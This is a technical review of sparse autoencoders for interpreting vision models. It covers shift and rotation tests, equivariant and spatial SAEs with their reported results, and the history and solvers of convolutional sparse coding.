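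The latent therefore seems more likely to encode off-centre content than location, but the published examples can't settle the question. Mirroring the pictures wouldn't settle it either, because that reverses both the animal's side and the direction it faces. A test would have to move the animal across the picture without turning it around. If the active cell follows the animal at a constant distance, the latent encodes relative position; if the latent switches off once the animal crosses the middle, it encodes location.

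### A shift test for SAE codes

Zhang's comparison of feature maps needs little change to work on codes. For layer 4a, it could run as follows:

1. Cut a 224-pixel crop from a larger photograph. Cut a second crop 16 pixels to the left of it, and a third 8 pixels to the left, so that the content moves right by one stride and by half a stride.
2. Run all three through the network and the SAE, and put the codes back into their grids.
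3. Realign them. After a full-stride shift, compare each original cell with the cell one column to the right in the new grid. After a half-stride shift, the content lies between two cells, so compare with both.
4. Record the cosine similarity of the codes and the share of active latents that they have in common.

The full-stride shift measures border effects. At 4a, only about 4 × 4 central cells have receptive fields entirely inside the picture, and 12 of them stay clear of the padding in both crops. Their codes must agree up to rounding error, so any mismatch there points to a bug. Mismatches nearer the edge come from the border, but they mix the effect of the zeros with that of new content entering the crop. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoided both effects by using circular padding and circular shifts, so that content leaving one side returns on the other.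 Switching to circular padding in a network trained with zero padding could itself alter the activations.

The half-stride shift measures sensitivity to offset. It needs a baseline, such as the similarity between the codes of neighbouring cells in the unshifted grid, which are a full stride apart. If codes half a stride apart are no more similar than those of neighbouring cells, the dictionary handles offsets poorly. The channel vectors need the same comparison to show whether the instability comes from the SAE or the network. If the vectors barely change but the codes share only half their latents, the instability comes from the SAE.

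To find duplicated latents, a researcher could slide the crop one pixel at a time through a whole stride and add up each latent's activation over the central cells. If one latent is active for the first eight offsets and another for the rest, for example, the two probably represent a single pattern.

### Rotation

Convolution doesn't share weights between orientations, so a network has to learn separate detectors to recognise curves at every angle. An SAE then finds a separate latent for each, with nothing to show that these latents represent the same feature at different angles.

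Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, addresses this by training on transformed copies of each image. The transformations are 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection, which makes 32. The encoder receives one channel vector from the untransformed image. The decoder must predict the vectors at the corresponding point in all 32 versions:

$$\hat{x} = \big[\hat{a}(g_1 X),\ \hat{a}(g_2 X),\ \dots,\ \hat{a}(g_{32} X)\big].$$

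Each atom therefore has 32 blocks, which show how the feature's representation changes as the image rotates. To check whether two latents are rotated versions of each other, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one atom in every way that corresponds to a transformation and takes the highest cosine similarity with the other atom. Gorton samples only within a circular mask to avoid edge effects from rotation.

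At layer 3b of InceptionV1, this similarity measure grouped the latents into families, such as curves and lines, that largely matched those earlier researchers had identified by hand. As expected from their symmetries, a line detector's blocks matched after half a turn, while a curve detector's matched only after a full turn. Gorton reports clearer families than those from an ordinary SAE, but bases this on comparing two-dimensional maps by eye, without a score for how well either matches the known families.

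Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, use a more compact method. They train the SAE to give the same code whichever way the image is turned, and separately learn a matrix $M$ that predicts how the activations change. If $a(X)$ is the activation vector and $g$ is a quarter turn, then

$$a(g^pX) \approx M^p\, a(X).$$

A group crosscoder's atoms grow with the number of transformations, whereas this method needs only one matrix for rotations and a second for reflections. How well the matrix works depends on the network. The table compares the share of variance it explains under quarter turns with the share explained by assuming that rotation changes nothing. The last column is calculated from the other two.

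| Network and images | Learned matrix | No change assumed | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom (a vision transformer), blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The scores for real images are high in large part because the activations hardly change under rotation. For galaxies, the matrix explains only about a third of the change that does occur.

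Erdogan and Lucic trained simple classifiers on the codes from equivariant SAEs, ordinary SAEs (including some with four times as many latents) and group crosscoders. The equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers on shapes, galaxies and blood cells, although they generally reconstructed the galaxy and blood-cell activations less well than ordinary SAEs. Galaxy and cell types don't depend on orientation, so those two tasks favour codes that leave it out. The shapes are a fairer test because most of the shape tasks involved predicting position or orientation.

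The same approach might merge latents that differ only in their sub-stride offset. A researcher could replace the rotated copies with copies shifted by 0 to 15 pixels, and train one latent to predict the channel vector at each offset. Azulay and Weiss show that when a feature map has no aliasing, its value between two grid points is a weighted sum of the values at the grid points around it. But an encoder that receives only one channel vector lacks those neighbouring values. It could learn how the vector usually changes when a pattern moves by half a stride, but it couldn't calculate the change for a particular image.

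## Does ignoring neighbours harm the features that are learned?

A position-wise SAE uses the same atoms across the whole grid but chooses among them separately in each cell. Two groups of researchers, one working on text and one on images, argue that choosing separately builds a false assumption into training and splits features that should stay together. In the image experiments, features were better when the loss linked neighbouring positions, but the improvement is smaller and less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

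### The prior inside the loss

The training loss of an SAE can be read as a statement about probability. Suppose each channel vector is $x_p = Dz_p$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every channel. Someone who knows the dictionary $D$ and wants the most probable codes for all $P$ positions of an image (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) has to minimise

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\lVert x_p - Dz_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \log \Pr(z_1, \dots, z_P).$$

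The last term contains the prior, which is how probable a set of codes is before anyone looks at the image. Up to a constant factor, this expression equals the SAE's loss with an L1 penalty if the prior is

$$\Pr(z_1, \dots, z_P) \propto \prod_{p=1}^{P} \exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\lVert z_p\rVert_1\Big).$$

Because this prior is a product with one factor per position, it treats positions as independent, so finding grass in one cell doesn't change the probability of finding it in the next. The order of the factors doesn't matter either, which also explains why scrambling a grid together with its codes leaves the loss unchanged. TopK has no penalty to convert into a prior, but it also has no term that links one cell to its neighbour.

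Treating neighbouring positions as independent is a wrong prior, and it can do damage here because the data often don't determine which latents to use. A dictionary with several times as many atoms as channels usually offers many ways to reconstruct a vector almost equally well, so small differences between two patches of the same lawn can lead the encoder to use different latents for them.

### The argument began with language models

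Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, made this argument about tokens in a text. They found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. Some of that is automatic, because 500 vectors span up to 500 dimensions and part of any vector falls into that space by chance, but the vectors of a text are plainly not independent.

They also prove that some nearby vectors must activate different sets of latents if the vectors around a point can vary in $m$ independent directions and the SAE reconstructs them well using only $K \le m$ latents at a time. In their language models, activations varied in more directions as a text went on, while the usual limit on active latents stays the same throughout.

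Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary SAEs, divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part, and applies a sparse code only to the novel part. Codes from both methods were compared with the slow and fast changes in activations along the text, using a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary SAE codes scored 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part. The predictable code from Temporal Feature Analysis scored 0.75 with the slow part.

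In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of tokens from the same event were much more alike than those of tokens from different events, whereas SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event. SAE codes also grouped the words in sentences such as "The old man the boat" according to the misleading first reading.

Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, so the extra structure doesn't seem to harm reconstruction, although the comparison favours the method because its predictable code can use any number of latents. Lubana and colleagues note that their method still assumes the novel parts are independent of one another, which may be false. They also report that it worked less well in a deep layer of one model, where the novel part dominated, and suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers.

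### Neighbouring patches in DINOv2

Mencattini and colleagues applied the argument to images. They first checked whether neighbouring patches are dependent in DINOv2, which turns a 224-pixel picture into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. They measured how much of a patch's vector its neighbours could explain, then did the same with an equal number of random patches from the same picture to control for whatever the whole picture has in common. The neighbours explained more than the random patches, and nearby patches were more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

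Some of this excess may come from neighbouring patches having similar positions, rather than from the content of the picture. A vision transformer receives each patch's position as part of its input, and when the researchers averaged the vectors at each position over many images, the averages still formed a recognisable grid. Comparing neighbours with random patches from elsewhere in the picture doesn't control for this, but subtracting each position's average first would.

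### A smooth part and a local part

The simplest remedy would be to penalise any difference between neighbouring codes, but this would also blur real boundaries. Mencattini and colleagues instead write each code as a sum $z_p = s_p + r_p$. The smooth part $s_p$ is for content that continues across patches, such as a wall. The local part $r_p$, which they call the innovation, is for departures from it, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. With a slight simplification, the loss of their Spatial-SAE for one image is

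$$\tfrac12\sum_p \lVert x_p - D(s_p + r_p)\rVert^2 + \lambda_S\sum_p\lVert s_p\rVert_1 + \lambda_R\sum_p\lVert r_p\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{p\sim q}\lVert s_p - s_q\rVert^2 + \kappa\sum_p\lVert r_p\rVert^2 - \sum_{p\sim q}\lVert r_p - r_q\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $p \sim q$ means that two patches are neighbours and each pair counts once. The first three terms are the familiar reconstruction error and sparsity penalties. In the bracket, the first sum charges the smooth part for every difference between neighbours. The last sum does the opposite and rewards the local part for such differences. On its own, that reward would let the loss fall forever as activations grew, so the $\kappa$ term charges for their size. The constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep the two terms together from going below zero.

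A row of eight cells shows how this works. Suppose a latent is active in four of them, either in one block or in every other cell. The L1 penalty is 4 both times, so a position-wise loss can't tell the two patterns apart. The graph terms can (for this row, $\kappa \approx 3.85$):

| Activations along the row | Charge in the smooth part | Charge in the local part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 14.4 |
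| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 7 | 8.4 |

A "grass" latent that stays on across a lawn now adds no penalty in the smooth part, while each switch between two equally strong grass latents adds 2.

The encoder is divided in the same way. It computes the smooth code from the 12 nearest patches, excluding the patch itself. The average of these neighbours is the query for an attention step that weights and combines them, and the encoder then makes the result sparse. A second encoder encodes what the smooth code did not reconstruct. In the TopK version for DINOv2, 14 of a patch's 16 active latents belong to the smooth part and 2 to the local part, so most of a patch's description comes from its neighbours.

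The spatial version was trained on batches of 16 whole images, or 4,096 patches, while the standard SAEs were trained on batches of 4,096 shuffled patches. Using so few images per batch made the gradients noisier, which if anything put the spatial version at a disadvantage.

### Synthetic images with known concepts

Nobody knows the true features of DINOv2, so Mencattini and colleagues first built artificial activations from 256 known concepts packed into 32 dimensions. They varied the smoothness and size of the concepts' regions, and trained 300 matched pairs of SAEs for each of four SAE types. The table gives the share of pairs in which the spatial version performed better. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a latent's activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

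| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms match true concepts | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Atoms mix fewer concepts | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| Latents fire in the right places | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper's figure of 288 improvements in 300 settings is for the average over the four types of autoencoder. JumpReLU improved both concept recovery and reconstruction, whereas the other types recovered concepts better but reconstructed less accurately. This exception disappeared on real activations, where the spatial JumpReLU version reconstructed considerably less, so it is weak evidence that features can improve without a loss of accuracy.

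The win rates are weak evidence about the prior, because in these runs the spatial SAE received the smooth and local signals separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. Even without the graph terms, a version that received the separate signals beat the standard SAE in 98% or 99% of configurations on each measure of concept recovery.

The informative comparison is therefore between two models that both get the hint, only one of which has the graph terms. Across 159 TopK configurations, the graph terms at their weakest setting improved the match to true concepts and the purity of the atoms in 96% of cases, and firing in the right places in 91%. The gain in F1, a score that combines missed and false activations, reached 6.9 percentage points. At ten times that strength, concept match and purity improved in only 64% of cases, and firing in the right places in 79%. The prior therefore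 helps on this data if it is tuned well.

The researchers avoided drawing the data from their own prior, because a win would then have been unsurprising. They made smooth concepts by diffusing random noise over the grid and local ones by placing small patches of activity at random. But each local concept was active only on alternate cells, like the black squares of a chessboard, which is close to the pattern that the local penalty favours most. The data don't match the prior exactly, but they contain the two kinds of structure that the method is designed to find. A harder test would include concepts that are neither smooth nor alternating.

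### What changed on real activations

On DINOv2, the model has to find the smooth and local parts itself. Mencattini and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of photographs with every region labelled by people as sky, wall, car and so on. For each class, they picked the latent whose active patches best matched the labelled region and computed its F1. They divided this by the F1 of a simple classifier trained on the same activations, and left out classes the classifier couldn't find reliably. This normalised F1 measures how much of the recoverable information about a class a single latent captures.

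| Type of SAE | Normalised F1, standard → spatial | Variance explained ($R^2$), standard → spatial |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 → 65.4 | 70.4% → 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 → 60.3 | 69.2% → 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 → 55.5 | 53.7% → 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 → 56.7 | 52.2% → 41.4% |

For TopK, a second measure called region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. It compares the codes of two patches in the same labelled region with those of two patches the same distance apart in different regions, so closeness alone doesn't raise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, also rated the spatial latents higher with the source SAE hidden. It rated how well a latent's activation map covered an object and how consistently the latent picked out one concept. All these measures also improved on COCO-Stuff, another set of labelled photographs, without further tuning.

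The loss in reconstruction accuracy is large, especially at fine scales. The standard SAE's advantage in $R^2$ was 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the grid and 0.37 for patterns that change from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues consider fine scales a good place to lose accuracy because they believe concepts don't occur at such fine scales. That is fair for skies and walls, but not obviously for outlines, thin objects or small parts, which the labels mostly leave out.

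### Is the comparison fair without equal reconstruction?

The researchers respond to the loss of accuracy by arguing that reconstruction is the wrong main criterion. They rely on *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026). If two concepts nearly always occur together, an SAE with a separate atom for each needs two active latents to reconstruct them, while an SAE with a single mixed atom needs only one. When the number of active latents is limited, the mixed dictionary reconstructs better but is harder to interpret. The same paper proves that requiring purer atoms can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and accuracy, and will often worsen it.

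This shows that an SAE with lower reconstruction may have better features. It doesn't show that giving up reconstruction makes them better, and an SAE that explains only half the variance may be missing features altogether. Mencattini and colleagues also trained both kinds of SAE with between 8 and 256 active latents per patch, which allows a comparison at roughly equal reconstruction:

| TopK model | Active latents per patch | $R^2$ | Normalised F1 |
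|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

At 61%, the spatial version keeps a three-point advantage but uses eight times as many latents. At about 70%, it uses sixteen times as many and has no advantage. The spatial SAE at a low budget is the better choice for someone who only wants a clean detector for each object class, but the case for using a spatial SAE is much weaker if the goal is to account for most of what a layer represents.

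The table also shows that cutting the standard SAE from 16 latents to 8 lowered its $R^2$ by nine points but raised its F1 by only half a point, so weaker reconstruction alone doesn't explain the spatial SAE's good F1 score.

### Do the scores just reward smoothness?

Penalising differences between neighbours produces smoother maps, and several of the scores favour smooth maps. F1 on labelled regions is higher when a latent covers an entire car, so a latent that fires only on wheels would score badly on "car" even if it found every wheel and nothing else. The instructions for rating activation maps also list complete coverage of the object as a criterion.

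An experiment with the strength of the penalty goes some way towards answering this. It used a simpler spatial SAE whose encoder sees only the patch itself, so the loss alone links neighbouring codes. The medians below cover 14 matched pairs for each change in $\mu$:

| Change in penalty strength $\mu$ | Normalised F1 | Region coherence | $R^2$ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | +6.5 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
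| 0.001 to 0.01 | +6.8 | +0.1 | −25.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | −43.1 | +16.0 | −27.9 |

In the last row, coherence rises sharply but the latents stop matching the labelled classes, so high coherence alone is poor evidence of good features. F1 does not rise with coherence, so it isn't just a measure of smoothness.

The first row is the strongest evidence that ignoring neighbours does harm. With the model, data and position-wise encoder unchanged, switching on a weak penalty improves F1 in all 14 pairs but makes reconstruction moderately worse. Replacing this encoder with the attention-based one added a median of only 2 points, and a convolution over the neighbours added nothing to F1. Most of the benefit seems to come from changing the SAE's training objective, and less from giving its encoder more of the image.

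However, smoothing the whole code worked less well than dividing it into smooth and local parts. With the same weak penalty, the undivided code's F1 was on average 6.1 points lower, even though it was slightly more coherent. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap. The best undivided model reached an F1 of 66.0, against 71.0 for the best divided model, which explained only 35% of the variance.

The ratings by a language model deserve less weight. They cover one training run and only the best latent for each class, so they are weak evidence about a typical latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello had themselves found that automated interpretability scores tracked the mixing of concepts worse than much simpler measures, although they tested SAEs for language models and a different scoring method. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared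 common measures on vision SAEs and found that the measures correlated neither with one another nor with an automated score checked against human judgements. F1 at least compares latents with fixed human labels, though only for things that people chose to label.

### Correlated codes under an independent prior

A position-wise SAE does not make its codes independent, because the MAP estimate depends on the data as well as the prior. Similar vectors will usually get similar codes whatever the prior.

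In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) ran DINOv2 on video and measured the correlation between consecutive frames at the same grid position. It was 0.435 for the raw features and 0.277 for the codes of a standard TopK SAE. They attribute the 36% drop to TopK, which can pick different latents when the image changes slightly.

We should expect any sparse code to lower the correlation somewhat. The SAE activates 64 of 6,144 latents, or about 1%. If two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.435 and we record only whether each is in its top 1%, the records have a correlation of about 0.09. The SAE's 0.277 is well above that, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 0.435 is a fault.

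Dokme and Vishwanath then added losses that reward similar codes for neighbours. The strongest version raised the correlation between frames to 0.462, so the codes became steadier than the features they describe. But the latents didn't become purer by the study's own measure, which scores how similar the clips that most activate a latent are to one another:

| Training | Purity score |
|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.365 |
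| Agreement between frames | 0.327 |
| Agreement between frames and between horizontal neighbours | 0.328 |
| Agreement along a row-by-row scan of the grid | 0.366 |

The third variant mostly pairs neighbours in the same frame, so it is the closest to the still-image case, and its score is almost the same as the standard SAE's. The best configurations helped a classifier recognise actions, but the result is independent evidence that making codes steadier does not necessarily make features cleaner. It doesn't directly contradict the Spatial-SAE results, because these losses push whole codes to agree and have no separate part for local detail.

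Research on text raises a similar doubt about whether features should be smooth. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla et al., 2025) rewards agreement between adjacent tokens for only some latents and leaves the rest free to change. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that even latents for abstract concepts often fire at scattered positions. It averages activations over a whole passage, so a concept can count as present without being active at every token. Images have scattered concepts too, such as birds in a flock or lit windows in a building at night.

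### Correlated features are a separate problem

So far, correlation has meant that the same latent tends to be active at neighbouring positions. Two different features can also be correlated because they often occur in the same vector, as fur and whiskers do. This second kind of correlation can harm a dictionary even when every training vector comes from a different photograph.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give an example with two features and an SAE that has a single latent. The second feature appears only when the first does, in 20% of those cases. Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also mixes in some of the second, with about a quarter of the weight, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. They call this hedging. When the two features are merely correlated and the SAE has a latent for each, it learns both correctly.

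Hedging therefore requires too few latents as well as correlation. In SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell steeply as the number of latents grew, but some remained even at 65,536. The image SAEs discussed so far all have far fewer latents, though vision models may also have fewer features to represent.

A related fault, absorption, gets worse with more latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for grass and another for tall grass. The sparsity penalty favours activating one latent even where both should be active, so the "tall grass" latent may come to represent both concepts, and the "grass" latent stays inactive wherever the grass is tall. The activation map for "grass" then has a gap in those areas.

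Mencattini and colleagues call such holes fragmentation, and name the pressure to mix features as one of its causes, along with the independence prior. A spatial penalty could fill the hole without removing its cause, because it raises the loss when the "grass" latent is inactive next to cells where it is active. So the improvement from the penalty doesn't show how much of the damage came from ignoring neighbours. Varying the number of latents would help separate the causes, because hedging should shrink and absorption should grow as the number increases.

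The two kinds of correlation are connected in a convolutional network, because neighbouring objects in an image can fall within the same receptive field and produce features that occur together in one vector. For example, the receptive field of a cell at the edge of a lawn may also include a dog standing on the grass.

### From patches to feature maps

None of these experiments used a convolutional network. DINOv2's patches don't overlap, and its neighbouring vectors are related through attention, position inputs and the content of the picture. In a convolutional network, neighbouring vectors depend on mostly the same pixels. This could keep a position-wise SAE's codes fairly consistent between neighbours even without a spatial penalty, so adding one could help less.

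Accounting for neighbours could also harm some features. The best-known features of InceptionV1 include curve detectors, which follow outlines and may be active in a strip only one cell wide. Fine stripes can produce opposite responses in adjacent cells, as the seven-pixel filter showed. A smoothness penalty would discourage such features unless the local part had enough latents for them. The 14 to 2 split that worked best for TopK on DINOv2 was chosen for how well single latents match labelled objects and regions. The early layers of InceptionV1 would probably need a very different split.

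## How does convolutional sparse coding learn shift-invariant dictionaries?

Convolutional sparse coding describes a whole image as a sum of small patterns placed at a few locations. A pattern can go anywhere in the image, so the method needs to learn it only once. Earlier methods coded overlapping pieces of an image separately, which filled their dictionaries with shifted copies of the same patterns. Researchers developed convolutional sparse coding for raw images and sounds, long before anyone trained SAEs on feature maps.

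### Where the shifted copies come from

In 1996, Olshausen and Field cut small patches out of natural photographs and learned a dictionary from them. Signal processing had mostly used fixed, ready-made dictionaries until then, as Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) recount in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*. If the columns of $X$ are the patches, the task is to find atoms $B$ of limited length and sparse codes $Z$ that minimise

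$$\lVert X - BZ \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert Z \rVert_1 .$$

This objective has the same two terms as an SAE's loss, but there is no encoder, so a solver computes each patch's code by minimising the objective. The atoms that Olshausen and Field obtained were mostly edges at different angles and scales, much like the patterns that neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Colour added little variety in a dictionary that Mairal and colleagues trained on colour patches. About 230 of its 256 atoms were grey or nearly grey, and the rest paired opposite colours such as blue and yellow.

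Many edge atoms are translations of one another. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, attribute this to the requirement that the dictionary reconstruct every patch in isolation. A one-dimensional example shows how it happens. Take a signal of eight samples that contains a single motif, 0.6 followed by 0.8:

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.$$

Five patches of length four fit into this signal, and the motif has a different position in each:

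| Patch | Atom of length one that fits it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

The patch dictionary needs five atoms to describe every patch with one coefficient, three for the whole motif at different positions and two for the pieces cut off at the patch edges. One occurrence of the motif then produces five non-zero coefficients. A convolutional model represents the same occurrence with one atom, (0.6, 0.8), and one non-zero coefficient at the fourth sample.

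The number of copies grows quickly in two dimensions. A 5 × 5 pattern fits entirely inside a 12 × 12 patch at 64 positions, and the patch's edges can cut it off at another 192. Real dictionaries don't contain all of these copies, because one atom can approximate its nearest shifts, but each copy they do contain takes the place of some other pattern.

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) found the same redundancy in an autoencoder trained on whole pictures of faces. The autoencoder learned separate atoms for mouths, noses and glasses in different positions. Smaller patches leave less room for shifts, but Makhzani and Frey point out that they also miss larger structures, with 1 × 1 patches as the extreme case.

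### One filter for every location

Convolutional sparse coding replaces the separate patches with a single sum over the whole image $x$:

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i * z_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a small filter, and each $z_i$ is a coefficient map about as large as the image and mostly zero. The convolution $d_i * z_i$ puts a copy of the filter wherever the map is non-zero, scales it by the value there, and adds the copies up where they overlap. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, give the usual objective, which for one image is

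$$\min_{\{d_i\},\{z_i\}}\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i} d_i * z_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert d_i\rVert_2 = 1 .$$

With several training images, each has its own coefficient maps, but all of them share the filters.

We can also write the sum as an ordinary matrix product, $x = D\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ contains all the coefficients. For the two-sample motif and a signal of length five, the matrix is

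$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column contains the same filter, shifted one step further down than in the previous column, and the last one wraps around to the top to avoid a special case at the border. The full dictionary still contains every shifted copy, but training doesn't have to learn the copies separately, because changing a filter changes all its copies. For an image of 143 × 143 pixels and 64 filters of 9 × 9, $D$ has 20,449 rows and about 1.3 million columns, but training adjusts only 5,184 numbers.

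Training alternates between finding the best coefficients with the filters fixed and finding the best filters with the coefficients fixed. Each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Optimizing the filters and coefficients together is not a convex problem, so Bristow and Lucey can't guarantee that training finds the best possible dictionary. In practice, they find that repeated runs reach solutions of similar quality with slightly different filters.

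### Would it be enough to use every patch?

Bristow and Lucey also say that patch-based and convolutional sparse coding behave the same way if the training set contains every patch of the image. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own explanation of the shifted copies, and the motif shows that the claim is only partly right.

The five patches in the table are all the patches in the signal. With only one atom in the dictionary, the convolutional model still reconstructs the signal perfectly. In the patch model, the best single atom accounts for only 44% of the sum of squares over the five patches (the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, 1.78, divided by the total of 4). The patch model still needs shifted copies when every patch is included, because the motif then appears at every possible offset.

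With five atoms, the patch model also reconstructs everything. Its coefficients add up to 4.4, compared with 1 for the convolutional model, but each sample of the motif belongs to four patches, so the patch loss counts its error four times. Dividing the patch loss by four puts the two losses on the same scale and gives a penalty of 1.1 for the patch model, compared with 1 for the convolutional model. So the remark is nearly true of the loss in this example, provided the patch dictionary has enough atoms for all the shifts. It isn't true of the number of atoms or active coefficients, which are both five times as high in the patch model.

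The two methods are equivalent when patches and filters are one cell wide, as in a position-wise SAE, because the patches then don't overlap.

### What the solver has to do

Convolutional sparse coding needs fewer atoms, but its codes are harder to compute. Kong and Fowlkes (2014), in *Fast Convolutional Sparse Coding (FCSC)*, explain that the convolutional model couples the codes of overlapping patches. A convolutional solver therefore has to find all the coefficients of an image together, whereas a patch-based solver can work on one patch at a time.

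*Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, 2011) uses coordinate descent, which changes one coefficient at a time. The solver first computes how strongly each filter matches the image at each location. For the motif, the match is 1 at the correct location and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 one step to either side, because the shifted filter still overlaps half of the motif. The solver then picks the coefficient whose value would change most, which is the one at the correct location, and sets it to $1 - \lambda$. Next it subtracts the effect of this change from the neighbouring matches, which reduces them from 0.48 to $0.48\lambda$. That is below the threshold $\lambda$, so both neighbours stay at zero and the model describes the motif only once.

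The solver speeds up the subtraction by storing the similarity of every pair of filters at every relative shift, which takes a 17 × 17 table per pair for 9 × 9 filters. Fewer coefficients contribute to the outermost pixels, and those coefficients can grow too large, so Kavukcuoglu masks the border.

Other solvers use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves and turns convolution into multiplication. The fitting problem then splits into a small problem for each frequency. But the sparsity penalty applies to locations, not frequencies. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) deals with this by keeping two versions of the code. It fits one to the image frequency by frequency, shrinks the other towards zero location by location, and repeats both steps while pulling the two versions together.

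Updating the filters this way takes more computation than updating the codes, as Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg explain. Each image has its own code, and the equations for it have a simple structure that allows a direct formula. All $K$ training images share the filters, so the equations for the filters combine $K$ such structures, and applying the formula repeatedly takes time proportional to $K^2$. The solver must also keep the filters small, since the Fourier transform represents them at the full size of the image. The transform also joins opposite edges of the image, which Bristow and Lucey warn can cause errors near the border.

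*Convolutional Dictionary Learning via Local Processing* (Papyan, Romano and colleagues, 2017) avoids the Fourier transform and returns to something similar to patches by dividing the image into slices. Each slice contains only what the filters placed at one location contribute, and a patch is the sum of all the slices that overlap it. In the motif example, five patches contain part of the motif, but a single slice contains all of it and the other slices are empty.

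Their algorithm starts with the patches themselves, divided by the number of pixels in each, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find a sparse code for each slice separately, with any standard method for patches.
2. Add up the slices and compare the result with the image.
3. Correct each slice according to the difference.
4. Update the filters to fit the slices.

Steps 1 and 4 are ordinary patch-based dictionary learning. Steps 2 and 3 require the slices to reconstruct the image jointly, so one slice can drop whatever another already covers. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of images. Papyan and colleagues compare their algorithm with a Fourier-based method, in which one term of the computation grows with the square of that number as long as there are fewer images than filters. They also report that their algorithm converges faster and reaches a better model.

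### Are the filters better?

Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, trained filters on large image windows to reduce the redundancy between codes at neighbouring locations. Patch-based training produced almost only edge detectors, while convolutional training also produced detectors for corners, crosses, gratings and spots with a contrasting surround. Kavukcuoglu's thesis, which covers the same work, shows two dictionaries of 128 atoms side by side, and the convolutional one covers orientations much more evenly.

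To test whether this variety is useful, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the filters in an object recognition system and ran it on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of objects. The system had one or two stages of filters, each followed by fixed operations such as contrast normalisation and pooling, and a simple classifier at the end. In some runs, they then fine-tuned all the filters with the labels. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The figures for random and patch-trained filters come from earlier experiments with the same design.

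| System | Random filters | Patch-trained | Convolutionally trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 53.3 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| One stage, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| Two stages | 62.9 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| Two stages, fine-tuned | 64.7 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

Convolutional training does better than patch training in every row, but the gap shrinks from 4.9 points in the first row to 0.8 in the last, which is smaller than the 1.5-point margin of error there. Kavukcuoglu suggests that fine-tuning may itself remove some of the redundancy between patch-trained filters, because it applies them convolutionally.

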